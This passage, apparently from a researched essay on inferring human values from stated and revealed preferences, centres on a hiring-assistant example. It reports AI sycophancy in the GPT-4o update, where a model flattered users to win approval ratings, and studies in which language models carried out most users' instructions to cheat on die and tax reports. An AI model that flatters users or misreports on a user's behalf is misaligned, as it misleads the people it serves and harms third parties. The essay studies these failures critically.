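Evidence from Twitter, now X, shows a gap of this kind, though a smaller one than the table might suggest. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The ranking was based on predicted engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

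Overall, readers liked the ranking's tweets slightly better than those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The ranking also selected tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and it left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so their behavior favored it even though their stated preferences about political tweets did not.

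Milli and colleagues didn't test whether people enjoyed the angry tweets and were embarrassed to admit it, but another of their results makes this less likely. For each person, they built a new timeline from the ten tweets that person liked best out of the roughly 20 they had rated. It contained less anger than Twitter's ranking and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many attacks on the other side. People trying to look fair-minded would presumably have rejected those too.

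A developer who switches from clicks to stated preferences may get a calmer system that is no less partisan. Milli and colleagues could partly avoid this by breaking ties in favor of tweets without partisan hostility, but that adds a value the users hadn't asked for.

The pattern may be different for race and religion. Milli and colleagues cite work by Agan and others, who found that ranking Facebook posts by engagement showed people more content from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. If recruiters behave the same way, some may favor applicants from their own country by reflex, without concealing a value or acting on one they endorse.

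The Twitter study has limits. The new timeline drew on only 20 tweets per person, half of which the engagement ranking had already selected. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They rated each tweet in a single sitting, so the results don't show whether they would still prefer the calmer timeline after a month.

### When users liked a flattering chatbot

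Chatbot users leave a similar record of their behavior, which helped mislead OpenAI about the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by exploiting evaluators' quirks instead of improving the answers. OpenAI had a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also had results that seemed good from a small trial, which looked at users' ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they used the product.

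Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process, so it had to weigh this impression against the positive numbers. It relied on the numbers, and later wrote that this had been the wrong call.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, that would shift influence from the impulsive self to the reflective one. This should help with users who enjoy a compliment but tire of it within a week, though it would do less for those who never discover that the praise was false. If a chatbot calls a bad business plan brilliant, the user may be sincerely satisfied for months, and neither anonymity nor longer observation would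 change their rating.

The episode is weaker evidence against user ratings than it may seem, because the update also changed the model's memory and its access to fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a test that isolated the effect of the ratings. The ratings were probably harmful as a training target but useful for detecting the problem, since user feedback was among the signals that alerted the company over the following weekend.

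OpenAI committed to blocking future launches over qualitative concerns, even when user trials look good. In effect, this lets people's stated judgment override behavior, though the judgment comes from OpenAI's own testers rather than the public.

### Does a model learn the value or the surface?

Even if people's choices faithfully reflect their values, a model still has to work out what those choices have in common. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen et al., 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment options. By coincidence, all of these doctors specialize in family medicine. An assistant could learn to look for either doctors who explain things or family doctors.

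The benchmark is designed to recreate this situation. A model first reads between 5 and 40 choices by an imaginary user, in which a value always appears with the same superficial feature. For example, the user might consistently prefer an AI that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The model then has to predict the user's choice when the writing styles are swapped, so that the harmless AI writes informally and the just one writes formally. If it predicts that the user will pick the harmless AI, it has followed the value rather than the writing style.

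Nine models went by the underlying value in only 30 percent of about 105,000 trials, when guessing would have given 50 percent. More examples made no real difference. Explicitly telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the figure to 33 percent, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 percent. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same families.

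In hiring, this kind of error could create discrimination that nobody intended. Suppose a recruiter always prefers applicants who do well on a practical test, and the best performers so far happen to come from the recruiter's own country. An assistant that generalized as these models did would more often than not learn to favor applicants from that country. It would then act on a prejudice the recruiter doesn't have, and the company might take its shortlists as proof that the recruiter had been hiding one.

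The test is deliberately harsh. The value and the feature fit the examples equally well, so a model that follows the feature hasn't made a logical error, and in real data the two would seldom match perfectly. Ashkinaze and colleagues had people check the materials, but told them which value the user held, so the study doesn't establish how often a human would pass. The models learned from examples in a prompt rather than from training, and none was newer than GPT-4.1 from April 2025, so the 30 percent figure isn't a reliable estimate for today's systems.

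The more lasting result may be that the models had trouble inferring values from the choices, even though they were good at recognizing which option matched which value when told which values were involved. A recruiter could therefore help the assistant a great deal by adding one sentence to the shortlists, such as "I chose these people for their test results."

### Choices made for an audience

That sentence might not be true, and the shortlists might not reflect what recruiters value either. Blair and colleagues' four conditions for misreporting apply to conduct as well as to answers. Each shortlist has the recruiter's name on it, managers can read it, and the recruiter probably knows what they would like to see. Suppose the company announces an audit and the share of recruiters who favor candidates of their own national origin drops from 35 to 20 percent. Their conduct has improved, which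 is what matters to applicants, but their values may not have changed.

Pressure can also make people act against their values. At the firm whose owner prefers people from his own region, recruiters who think this is wrong may still shortlist such people to keep their jobs. In Kuran's theory, openly siding with the government is itself a behavior. If a developer used attendance at a dictator's parades as the revealed behavior for measuring his support, the result would mostly reflect fear.

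A company could capture more natural behavior by recording people secretly, but only without their consent. Someone who clicks on a cruel joke has not agreed to have that click counted as a view about how an AI should treat others. People may also behave differently when a machine acts for them. For instance, they may let it cheat in ways they would avoid themselves, so even an accurate record of their own conduct may not show what they would do with an assistant.

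### Choosing from what is on offer

People can reveal a preference only among the options they have. A recruiter who would rather judge everyone by a practical test can't show this if the company doesn't offer one. The same recruiter, given an hour to review 200 applications, may favor familiar schools and employers, most of them in the recruiter's own country. In Milli and colleagues' study, some users might have welcomed polite tweets from their political opponents, but the 20 tweets they saw may have included few of these.

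An AI that learns from people's behavior then changes the options they choose from. Milli and colleagues point out that Twitter's ranking influences whom people follow, which determines what appears in their chronological timeline. Likewise, a hiring assistant trained on the old shortlists would put more applicants who share the team's national origin at the top of the screen. Recruiters would then choose more of them, and the company would train the assistant on those choices. After a few rounds, the 35 percent could rise to 50 percent without any recruiter changing their mind. The company could detect this by showing a random group of recruiters their applicants in random order and comparing their shortlists with those of other recruiters.

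## Should an AI act on prejudices that people hide?

Suppose the hiring company knew which 12 recruiters in every 100 secretly want its AI assistant to favor candidates of their own national origin. It could give those recruiters personal assistants that did this, but it would still have to decide whether that was right.

The company could have its assistants ignore whatever people are unwilling to say. The 12 recruiters would then get assistants that treat applicants equally. But the same rule fails at the firm whose owner prefers people from his own region. Of every 100 recruiters there, 35 sincerely support his preference, 10 openly oppose it, and 55 oppose it but say they support it. If the assistant ignores the hidden opposition, it counts 35 supporters against 10 opponents and discriminates. The reverse rule, always honoring a hidden value, protects applicants at the owner's firm but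 gives the hiring company 12 more assistants that discriminate.

Recruiters at one firm might hide their favoritism because their coworkers object to it, while recruiters at another hide that they value fairness because the owner objects to it. Concealment alone therefore doesn't settle how much weight a value deserves. Anyone who wants to treat the two firms differently has to look at what the recruiters are hiding.

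### Counting every preference

Some utilitarians think the content of a preference shouldn't matter. Utilitarians judge an action by the total welfare it produces, and preference utilitarians define welfare as people getting what they want. This has an egalitarian appeal because it weighs everyone's wants by the same standard, and no official decides whose are respectable. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) recounts the philosopher J.J.C. Smart's view that even a sadist's pleasure isn't bad in itself. On this view, people recoil from sadists because sadists do harm, which utilitarians already count.

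At the owner's firm, this view gives the hidden opposition full weight. At the hiring company, whether the assistant should discriminate depends on whether the recruiters gain more in total than the applicants lose. Suppose favoritism gives each recruiter who wants it 1 unit of satisfaction, the other recruiters don't care, and two foreign applicants lose 8 units each. If the company counts only the 10 recruiters who admit their preference, the gain of 10 is smaller than the loss of 16. If it also counts the 12 who hide it, the gain rises to 22, and on this view the assistant ought to discriminate.

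The philosopher R.M. Hare thought such examples too fanciful to test a moral theory. He conceded that a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews ought to prevail if it were intense enough to outweigh their suffering, but said that no actual Nazi's desire was that intense. Chang replies that the desire needn't be intense if there are enough Nazis and few enough victims. He also gives more ordinary cases, such as whether xenophobia should count as a reason for restricting immigration, though a biased shortlist is an even more ordinary case than these.

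### Leaving some preferences out

The economist John Harsanyi was a preference utilitarian, but he excluded some preferences. In an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he first replaced people's "manifest" preferences, which they show in their behavior, with the "true" ones they would have if they were rational and well informed. He then excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even where these were someone's true preferences. He argued that utilitarians care about other people's wants out of general goodwill, and that goodwill toward one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another out of spite. He still counted spiteful people as members of the moral community, but wrote that the hostile part of their personality "has no claim for a hearing".

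This filter removes a recruiter's wish to humiliate foreigners but keeps the dissent at the owner's firm, because that dissent isn't malicious. Much favoritism isn't malicious either. A recruiter may simply enjoy helping people from home, and Harsanyi at first counted partiality toward family and friends as an acceptable personal preference. He also acknowledged that he had no satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate.

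The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern the goods and opportunities a person enjoys, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. A white applicant might want a law school to exclude black people because this improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for them, which is an external one. Dworkin would count only personal preferences. He argued that if external preferences also count, people's chances depend partly on how much others like or respect them, and they are no longer treated as equals.

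Dworkin called counting external preferences double counting. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart objected that leaving them out looks more like undercounting the people who hold them. Dworkin also argued that utilitarians can't stay neutral about a Nazi's political preferences, because their own theory holds that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so they have to regard the Nazi's theory as false. Chang finds no strict contradiction here, because a utilitarian can think a view is false and still count it. But such a utilitarian is partly tallying opinions, and may have to sacrifice some people's interests to satisfy the mistaken theories of others.

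Dworkin's filter excludes the preference of the recruiter who enjoys helping compatriots, since that preference is about which other people get jobs. However, the filter removes too much at the owner's firm. Along with the owner's wishes, it discards the dissenting recruiters' belief that every applicant deserves a fair chance, because that belief is also about how others fare. Chang notes that Dworkin's argument about Nazism would also exclude preferences based on John Rawls's egalitarian theory of justice. The applicants' wish to be hired is personal and would still count, but the firm surveyed only its recruiters.

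A narrower filter works better in both cases. The legal scholar Edwin Baker, whom Chang cites, suggested that external preferences shouldn't count when they deny people's equal worth. That excludes contempt for foreigners and keeps the dissenters' belief in fair treatment. A recruiter who considers foreigners equally worthy but sympathizes more readily with compatriots is a less clear case. Another legal scholar, Paul Brest, considered racially selective sympathy unfair because it violates the Golden Rule, and the same reasoning seems to apply to national origin.

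The political philosopher Robert Goodin named this general approach in *Laundering preferences* (2010), a chapter first published in 1986. He observed that a theory concerned only with utility can't distinguish the benefit of feeding a starving person from the benefit of indulging that person's sadism. He proposed "input filters", which exclude certain preferences before anyone adds up the rest. According to Chang, Goodin justified these filters by the logic of the decision procedure itself, since a reason for adding up preferences is also a reason to count some kinds and not others. For example, if a company polls its recruiters because everyone's interests matter equally, it can't consistently use the poll to decide that some applicants' interests matter less.

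Chang would apply such filters only to preferences about other people's lives. Dworkin had proposed also discounting personal preferences that grow out of moral convictions. Chang objects that a planner who followed this advice would ignore the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling and might try to make them recycle less. On Chang's view, a chatbot should plan a user's meals around the user's religious rules, but it shouldn't give weight to the user's wish that the neighbors follow those rules too.

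### What people would want if they knew more

Some philosophers would improve a preference instead of removing it. In the 1980s, Peter Railton proposed that what is good for someone is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of that person would want their actual self to want. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, applied a similar idea to humanity. Under his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, to the extent that their wishes then agreed.

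At the hiring company, this might change the minds of recruiters who wrongly believe that foreign hires soon leave, but perhaps not of those who simply prefer their compatriots.

Sen and Williams point out that people under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage even to desire freedom, or may not desire it because of social conditioning. Some of the 35 sincere supporters at the owner's firm may have adapted to the owner in this way. An AI could use idealization to work out what they would think under a different boss. It would then give weight to a value that they don't yet hold, even secretly, and that no survey could find.

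It is hard to see how anyone could reliably work out what the recruiters would want if they were better informed. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) note that people's values change for many reasons besides learning facts. Their values may drift, or they may choose a new way of life or adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and their later preferences are then no better informed than their earlier ones. A designer would have to decide which of these changes to simulate, and could never ask the idealized recruiters whether the result was right. The owner might sincerely believe that his recruiters would agree with him if they understood the business as he does.

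### Norms for the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align AI systems with standards that suit their roles, rather than with preferences. They argue that RLHF doesn't really align a model with what raters want, although it is usually described that way. Raters typically judge whether an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness, so their choices are evidence about the standard. Under this proposal, a driverless car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant would do, which includes admitting uncertainty about what the user wants, leaving hard choices to the user, and refusing to harm other people.

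On this view, the hiring company asked its recruiters the wrong question. If the purpose of a shortlist is to find people who can do the job, national origin is irrelevant, however many recruiters secretly care about it. The company may also have asked the wrong people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the people most directly affected by a potential harm, partly because they tend to know more about it. Rejected applicants would be more likely to notice a form of discrimination that most raters miss, and that a model trained on the raters' average judgment probably wouldn't avoid.

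This approach is weak at the owner's firm, where the owner could define a recruiter's role as hiring people from his region, and 90 percent of his recruiters would say they agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people must negotiate the standards together, and that each affected person should receive a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. Applicants from other regions could reasonably reject the owner's justification. The hidden dissent is also useful evidence, because a norm that 65 of every 100 recruiters privately oppose is not a product of free agreement. But Li warns that negotiation burdens the groups who have to explain their values, and that the results may depend on whether those groups have the institutions to take part.

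Even fairly negotiated norms can become outdated. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that preference-based training relies on a snapshot of people's judgments that doesn't update automatically after the model is deployed.

### Who decides what to filter?

The main objection to filtering is that someone has to decide which preferences are unacceptable. A government could call its opponents' views antisocial, and a filter meant to remove prejudice would then remove dissent. Counting every preference doesn't avoid this problem entirely, because it means deciding that hostility toward applicants is a legitimate reason to reject them. Still, a filter gives its designer a power that needs limits, and defenders of filtering have proposed several.

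Dworkin's answer was to establish rights that rule out in advance the kinds of decisions that external preferences are likely to have tipped. He wanted this because a vote doesn't reveal how much of people's support comes from those preferences. A list experiment doesn't reveal it either. If an assistant has a fixed rule against using national origin, nobody needs to examine the recruiters' motives. Dworkin's rights also include freedom of expression, which protects dissenters.

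The law sets another limit. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a state couldn't deny a divorced mother custody of her child because of other people's prejudice against her interracial remarriage. The court wrote that private biases might be beyond the law's reach, but "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect".

Antidiscrimination law applies a similar principle to employers. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 generally forbids them to reject applicants because of national origin, whatever their recruiters want. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, note that the US doctrine of disparate treatment requires intent to discriminate, which is absent from most cases of algorithmic discrimination. The EU's rules on direct discrimination examine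 the grounds for a decision rather than the intention behind it, so they can cover more of these cases. A company that measured its recruiters' hidden prejudice and trained an assistant to act on it would struggle to deny that it intended to discriminate.

The law therefore gives a fairly clear answer in the hiring company's case, but it is a poor guide when it is unjust. Some American states prohibited interracial marriage until the Supreme Court struck down such laws in 1967. An assistant that used those laws to filter people's views would have discarded the views of people who secretly opposed the bans.

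Public justification offers a way to judge the law as well. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman argued that nobody may defend a legal system by claiming to be intrinsically superior to a fellow citizen. The recruiters who hide their favoritism would struggle to defend it to a foreign applicant without such a claim. The dissenters at the owner's firm have a reason that any applicant could accept, but they are afraid to give it. Whether a value counts should therefore depend on whether people *could* defend it to those it affects, not on whether they have dared to. This test keeps the main advantage of stated values, that others can challenge the reasons for them, without penalizing people for their silence.

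People may still disagree about which reasons are acceptable. Lima and colleagues asked 598 Americans about an algorithm that recommends job applicants for interviews. Depending on the version, it favored historically privileged groups among similarly qualified applicants, favored historically disadvantaged groups, or treated all groups equally. A control version didn't mention groups. Participants rated the algorithm's fairness and objectivity, their trust in it and their support for its use. The version that favored privileged groups got the lowest ratings on all four measures, and equal treatment got higher ratings than either kind of favoritism.

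Political leaning made no detectable difference to people's opinions of equal treatment. Liberals liked the version that favored disadvantaged groups about as much as equal treatment, while conservatives considered it as unfair as favoring the privileged. Reading about historical discrimination beforehand didn't detectably change participants' views. A developer could therefore easily defend a rule against favoring privileged groups, but would face much more disagreement over whether to compensate disadvantaged ones. Some participants may have condemned favoritism that they secretly welcome, but this matters less if the aim is to learn what people are prepared to defend rather than what they want.

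### Wishes that users leave unsaid

A personal assistant can encounter a hidden wish without a survey, because users may hint at something they wouldn't request openly. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied how the way people instruct a machine affects whether they get it to cheat for them. Participants privately observed ten rolls of a die and received one cent for every point reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

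Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine report them. In the rule-based version, participants specified which number the machine should report for each roll. In another version, they chose a set of training examples for it, in which the reports were honest, sometimes inflated or always six. In the goal-based version, they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The first study had 597 participants, and those assigned to a machine had to use it. The second had 801, and those offered a machine could report the rolls themselves instead. About half chose the machine, and the table shows their results.

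| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest | 95% interval, first study | 95% interval, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% | 90 to 98% | 93 to 99% |
| Machine, explicit rules | about 75% | 67 to 81% | 67 to 84% |
| Machine, chosen examples | about 50% | 43 to 60% | 37 to 58% |
| Machine, goal on a dial | about 15% | 8 to 19% | 10 to 25% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by plausible deniability. A person who turns a dial toward profit never has to write "report a six when I roll a two", and so can more easily keep feeling honest. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers found no clear pattern when they asked participants about their moral emotions. Some people may have turned the dial toward profit without realizing that the machine could only raise profit by misreporting the rolls. The remaining 85 percent may therefore not all have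 been hiding a wish to cheat, though the vague interface clearly made people ask for more dishonest results.

In another study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. The participants said that about a quarter of these instructions asked for some cheating. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

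Participants didn't ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from people, but the machines complied much more often. In this study and a similar one about reporting income for tax, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95 percent of such instructions in the die task and 60 percent in the tax task, though these models are now well out of date. The most effective safeguard was to add an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to each user's instructions, but developers can't write a specific ban for every task.

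A recruiter can hint too, for example by asking an assistant for "people who will fit in". From the recruiter's past shortlists, the assistant might guess that this means people of the same national origin. Apart from the privacy objections to such guesses, acting on this one would let the recruiter discriminate without asking for it. A sensible rule is that a hint should never get a user more than an open request would. The assistant may act on a guess that someone likes short answers, because it would give them on request. If it would refuse an open request to favor one national origin, it should also refuse to act on a hint.

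When a hint is unclear, the assistant can ask what the user means. Far fewer people cheated when they had to spell out the rules than when they could turn a dial. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easier for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret an instruction.

Asking recruiters about their views is riskier at the owner's firm, because a recruiter who typed "please ignore the owner's preference" would create a record that the owner might read. If the assistant is told only to find good candidates, it can judge everyone by their qualifications without asking. If the owner has told it to favor candidates from his region, it should refuse openly instead of pretending to comply. The owner would then know that the assistant had refused, but not which recruiters agreed with the refusal.

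## Can the three kinds of evidence be combined?

Developers can combine the three kinds of evidence. The weighted estimate for the recruiters combined a direct question with a list experiment, but it applied only to the group as a whole. To combine what one person says with what that person does, researchers treat both as noisy evidence of a value that nobody can observe directly.

### Words and clicks as evidence of one value

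This approach developed partly through assistance games, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows at the start. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), the appeal is that the machine succeeds only by serving the person's true goal, so it gains nothing by tricking them into a good rating and has a reason to ask questions.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed a single way to interpret the different kinds of evidence. It treats everything a person does as a choice among options, including options that nobody listed. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it continue, so the robot can infer that its plan was worse than stopping. Instructions are also choices, because the person could have said something else. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have told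 it to stand still, so the robot can infer that they want something else.

In their model, the chance that a person chooses an option is proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how reliably the person picks better options. When β is 0, every option is equally likely, and when β is high, the person almost always picks the best one. The RLHF formula is the version with two options and β = 1.

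Bayes' rule then converts the evidence into a belief. Suppose a user tells a news app that she wants less outrage news but keeps clicking on it. The app considers it equally likely beforehand that she does or doesn't want less, and assumes these chances:

| Evidence | If she means it | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| She says she wants less | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| She clicks on it | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Both (the two multiplied) | 0.45 | 0.32 |

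The chance that she means it is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.32), or 58 percent. Suppose that people who like outrage news are more embarrassed about it than the app assumed, so the share who would claim to want less is 0.8 instead of 0.4. The last figure in the table becomes 0.64, and the chance that she means it falls to 41 percent. An app that acts on the more likely explanation would then show her more outrage news, even though she has said and done the same things.

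A corrected estimate could supply the missing error rate. If 65 percent of users say they want less outrage news, a list experiment estimates the true share at 50 percent, and 90 percent of those who want less say so, then 45 of the 65 points are sincere. The other 20 come from the half who don't want less, so the error rate is 0.4. But ordinary sampling error with 2,000 respondents could have produced an estimate of 45 percent instead. That would change both the error rate and the starting odds, and the chance that she means it would be 51 percent.

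Multiplying the chances is also valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the person's value is known. If the app counts ten clicks as ten independent pieces of evidence, the chance that she means it drops to 2 percent. But all ten may come from one habit, in which case the other nine add little to the first. Because people click far more often than they state their values, this mistake gives behavior too much weight relative to speech.

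### Where do the error rates come from?

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that when a system misjudges how reliably people choose, overestimating their reliability does more harm than underestimating it. A system that assumes perfect choices treats every slip as strong evidence for the wrong goal, while one that assumes people make mistakes stays less certain.

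The researchers estimated people's reliability by giving them a known goal and recording how well they pursued it. Twenty pieces of feedback were enough to improve the results. A news app could similarly ask users to pick articles for someone who wants calm news, and count their mistakes. But this would measure carelessness, not concealment, because people have no reason to be embarrassed by a goal someone else assigned.

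Economists face the same difficulty. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) cites encouraging evidence that carefully designed questions predict real choices, but notes that earlier methods for combining stated and revealed data restricted how the two could differ. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) models choices and valuations as two noisy measures of what people prefer. In its analysis, anyone who assumed that preferences are stable would conclude that choices are the noisier measure.

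### What behavior can't reveal

However much data a company has, it can't learn the error rates from behavior without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a set of goals and a "planner", which turns the goals into behavior and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. Their first theorem is that for any behavior and any goals, some planner turns those goals into that behavior. This is true because one possible planner produces the observed behavior whatever the goals are.

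The user's clicks therefore fit at least three explanations:

- she wants outrage news and is good at finding it
- she wants to avoid it and consistently does the opposite of what she should
- she has no preference and clicks out of habit

Even an observer who knew what she would do in every possible situation couldn't tell these apart. The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do in such cases, doesn't help. Absurd explanations, such as that she has no goals, are about as simple as any explanation can be, because they add almost nothing to a description of the behavior. A realistic explanation has to specify many biases and the strength of each. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this makes it more complicated than the absurd ones.

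Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the ambiguity with a poker player, Alice, who calls with a strong hand. She may want Bob's money and think his cards are probably worse than hers. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. Watching her play other hands would help a human observer, but only because people already share many assumptions about what others want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that a machine needs some too.

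Adding statements doesn't remove the problem in principle, because speaking is also behavior. In the news example, suppose the app swaps the two columns of the table. Its predictions of how many users will make each combination of statements and clicks stay the same, but the chance that this user means what they said falls from 58 percent to 42. No amount of such data can show which version is right, so the app has to assume that people who want less outrage news are more likely to say so than people who don't.

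That assumption is usually safe, but it can be too weak to be useful. At the firm whose owner prefers people from his own region, most of the secret opponents say they agree with him, just as his sincere supporters do, so recruiters' agreement is almost no evidence that they sincerely support him. People also can't settle the matter by explaining which of their own choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such judgments vary with culture and even with the order of questions, and that people are partly unaware of their own biases.

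Combining words and actions can still work well when people are sincere but vague. *Masked IRL* (2025) describes a robot that learns from both demonstrations and spoken instructions. If someone gives an unclear instruction while guiding the robot around a laptop, the robot can infer from both that it should stay away from the laptop.

More realistic models of behavior would help, but Skalse and Abate argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that no practical model of how preferences produce behavior will be free of error. They cite experiments in which reducing the model's errors also reduced the errors in the inferred preferences. But their mathematical analysis in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred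 preferences.

### Asking when words and actions diverge

The app could also ask the user what she wants. Suppose showing her too much outrage news is as bad as showing her too little. At 58 percent confidence, the app's best guess is wrong 42 percent of the time. If her answer to a clear question would be right 90 percent of the time, asking reduces the error rate to 10 percent. But if the app were already 95 percent sure, an unexpected answer would still leave it 68 percent sure of its original view. It would act the same way whatever she said, so asking would waste her time. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a test of when assistants should ask, accordingly counts a question about a settled preference as an error.

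People's stated interests can differ from their behavior without conflicting with it. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 news readers with their clicks. For 77 percent, the category they read most was among those interests, but the overall match was only moderate. The paper's explanation is that people read widely and in changing circumstances, so an app that asked about every unexpected click would soon become tiresome. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) suggests a more selective method, in which a robot works out which preferences a person's demonstrations leave unclear and asks for corrections on those.

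Language models don't yet combine the three kinds of evidence reliably. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, gave five models 541 cases in which an assistant's stored information about an imaginary user conflicted. In some, the user's own account disagreed with what an observer would infer from their behavior. In others, the user kept adopting and abandoning a habit, or wanted different things in different settings. The models were better at recognizing the conflicts than at asking useful questions about them. When a separate memory system first extracted the information from long conversations, it often kept the facts but lost the context that explained the conflict. *ConInstruct* (2025) similarly found that models could often detect contradictory instructions but usually didn't mention them.

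*AssistanceZero* notes that RLHF discourages clarifying questions because it rewards a single highly rated answer. Assistance games would reward such questions, but they require heavy computation and a model of how people respond, which brings back the problem of error rates. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows that the computation is manageable in a limited class of games where the person acts to be understood. For example, a user could deliberately skip a tempting article to show what she wants. Her clicks would then be messages, though, and she could distort them as she does her words.

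A follow-up is still a direct question, which is the main weakness of asking. The 90 percent figure depends on the assumption that her second answer is independent of her first. If she exaggerated her dislike of outrage news out of embarrassment, she will probably do so again, especially if the app shows her a list of what she clicked. Asking works best when the mismatch comes from a change of circumstances, a vague instruction or a habit she hasn't noticed.

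### Thinking before answering

If people haven't thought about a question, a developer could help them reflect before measuring what they value. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried something like this with 20 American social media users aged 19 to 24. The participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The researchers asked them to design a news feed for an imaginary person, partly to reduce the pressure to look good. Participants found their feeds more satisfying and higher in quality than one designed to maximize engagement. Designing a feed also required them to weigh accuracy and diversity against entertainment and personal relevance, which a simple question about "quality" would not have done.

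This is only weak evidence for deliberation. The participants were judging their own work, and choosing for an imaginary person may bring out ideals they wouldn't live by. The researchers also excluded people whose stated preferences already matched their behavior. The study had no comparison group that answered quickly, so it can't show that reflection itself caused the result.

Better information can also change what people want. Kanwal and Tran report that, in their earlier research, students' preferences about education partly reflected mistaken beliefs about learning and changed when the researchers corrected those beliefs. But whoever chooses the information can influence the result. Group discussion also gives people an audience, and having an audience led Braghieri's students to alter their answers. A developer could reduce the second problem by letting people discuss the question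 and then answer privately.

### Do people tell an AI interviewer more?

A statement is better evidence when it is made in private. If privacy cut the share of outrage fans who claim to want less outrage from 40 to 20 percent, the chance that the news user means what she says would rise from 58 to 74 percent. Some researchers hope that AI interviewers could have this effect, since people may feel less judged by a machine. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, recommends considering them for topics such as money and sexuality, where a human interviewer might prompt socially desirable answers.

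So far the evidence is more about comfort and output than candor. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing finances, crime and violence with an AI interviewer as with a human one. But people who feel comfortable don't necessarily tell the truth, and respondents may have been polite about the new technology.

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a human or an AI interviewer. The students discussed times when they had needed help with their studies, including one when they hadn't asked for it. The AI interviewer asked more than twice as many questions and drew out about 65 percent more text per interview. Only students who talked to the AI skipped questions, which happened 22 times. They may have felt freer to decline, which is better than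 giving a false answer, or they may have been tired of so many questions.

None of these results shows that people admit more to an AI. The known social security fraudsters confessed less often to a computer than to a human interviewer. That computer wasn't a conversational AI, but the result is a reason not to assume that people are more honest with machines. A proper test would randomly assign people to an AI or a human interviewer and ask about something researchers could check in records.

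With an AI interviewer, respondents don't have to answer in front of another person, but there is still a transcript. Guven and colleagues ran a small model on their own computers so that no outside company received the answers. This would help respondents who worry about data leaks, but probably not recruiters whose employer owns the computers.

### A different target for each kind of decision

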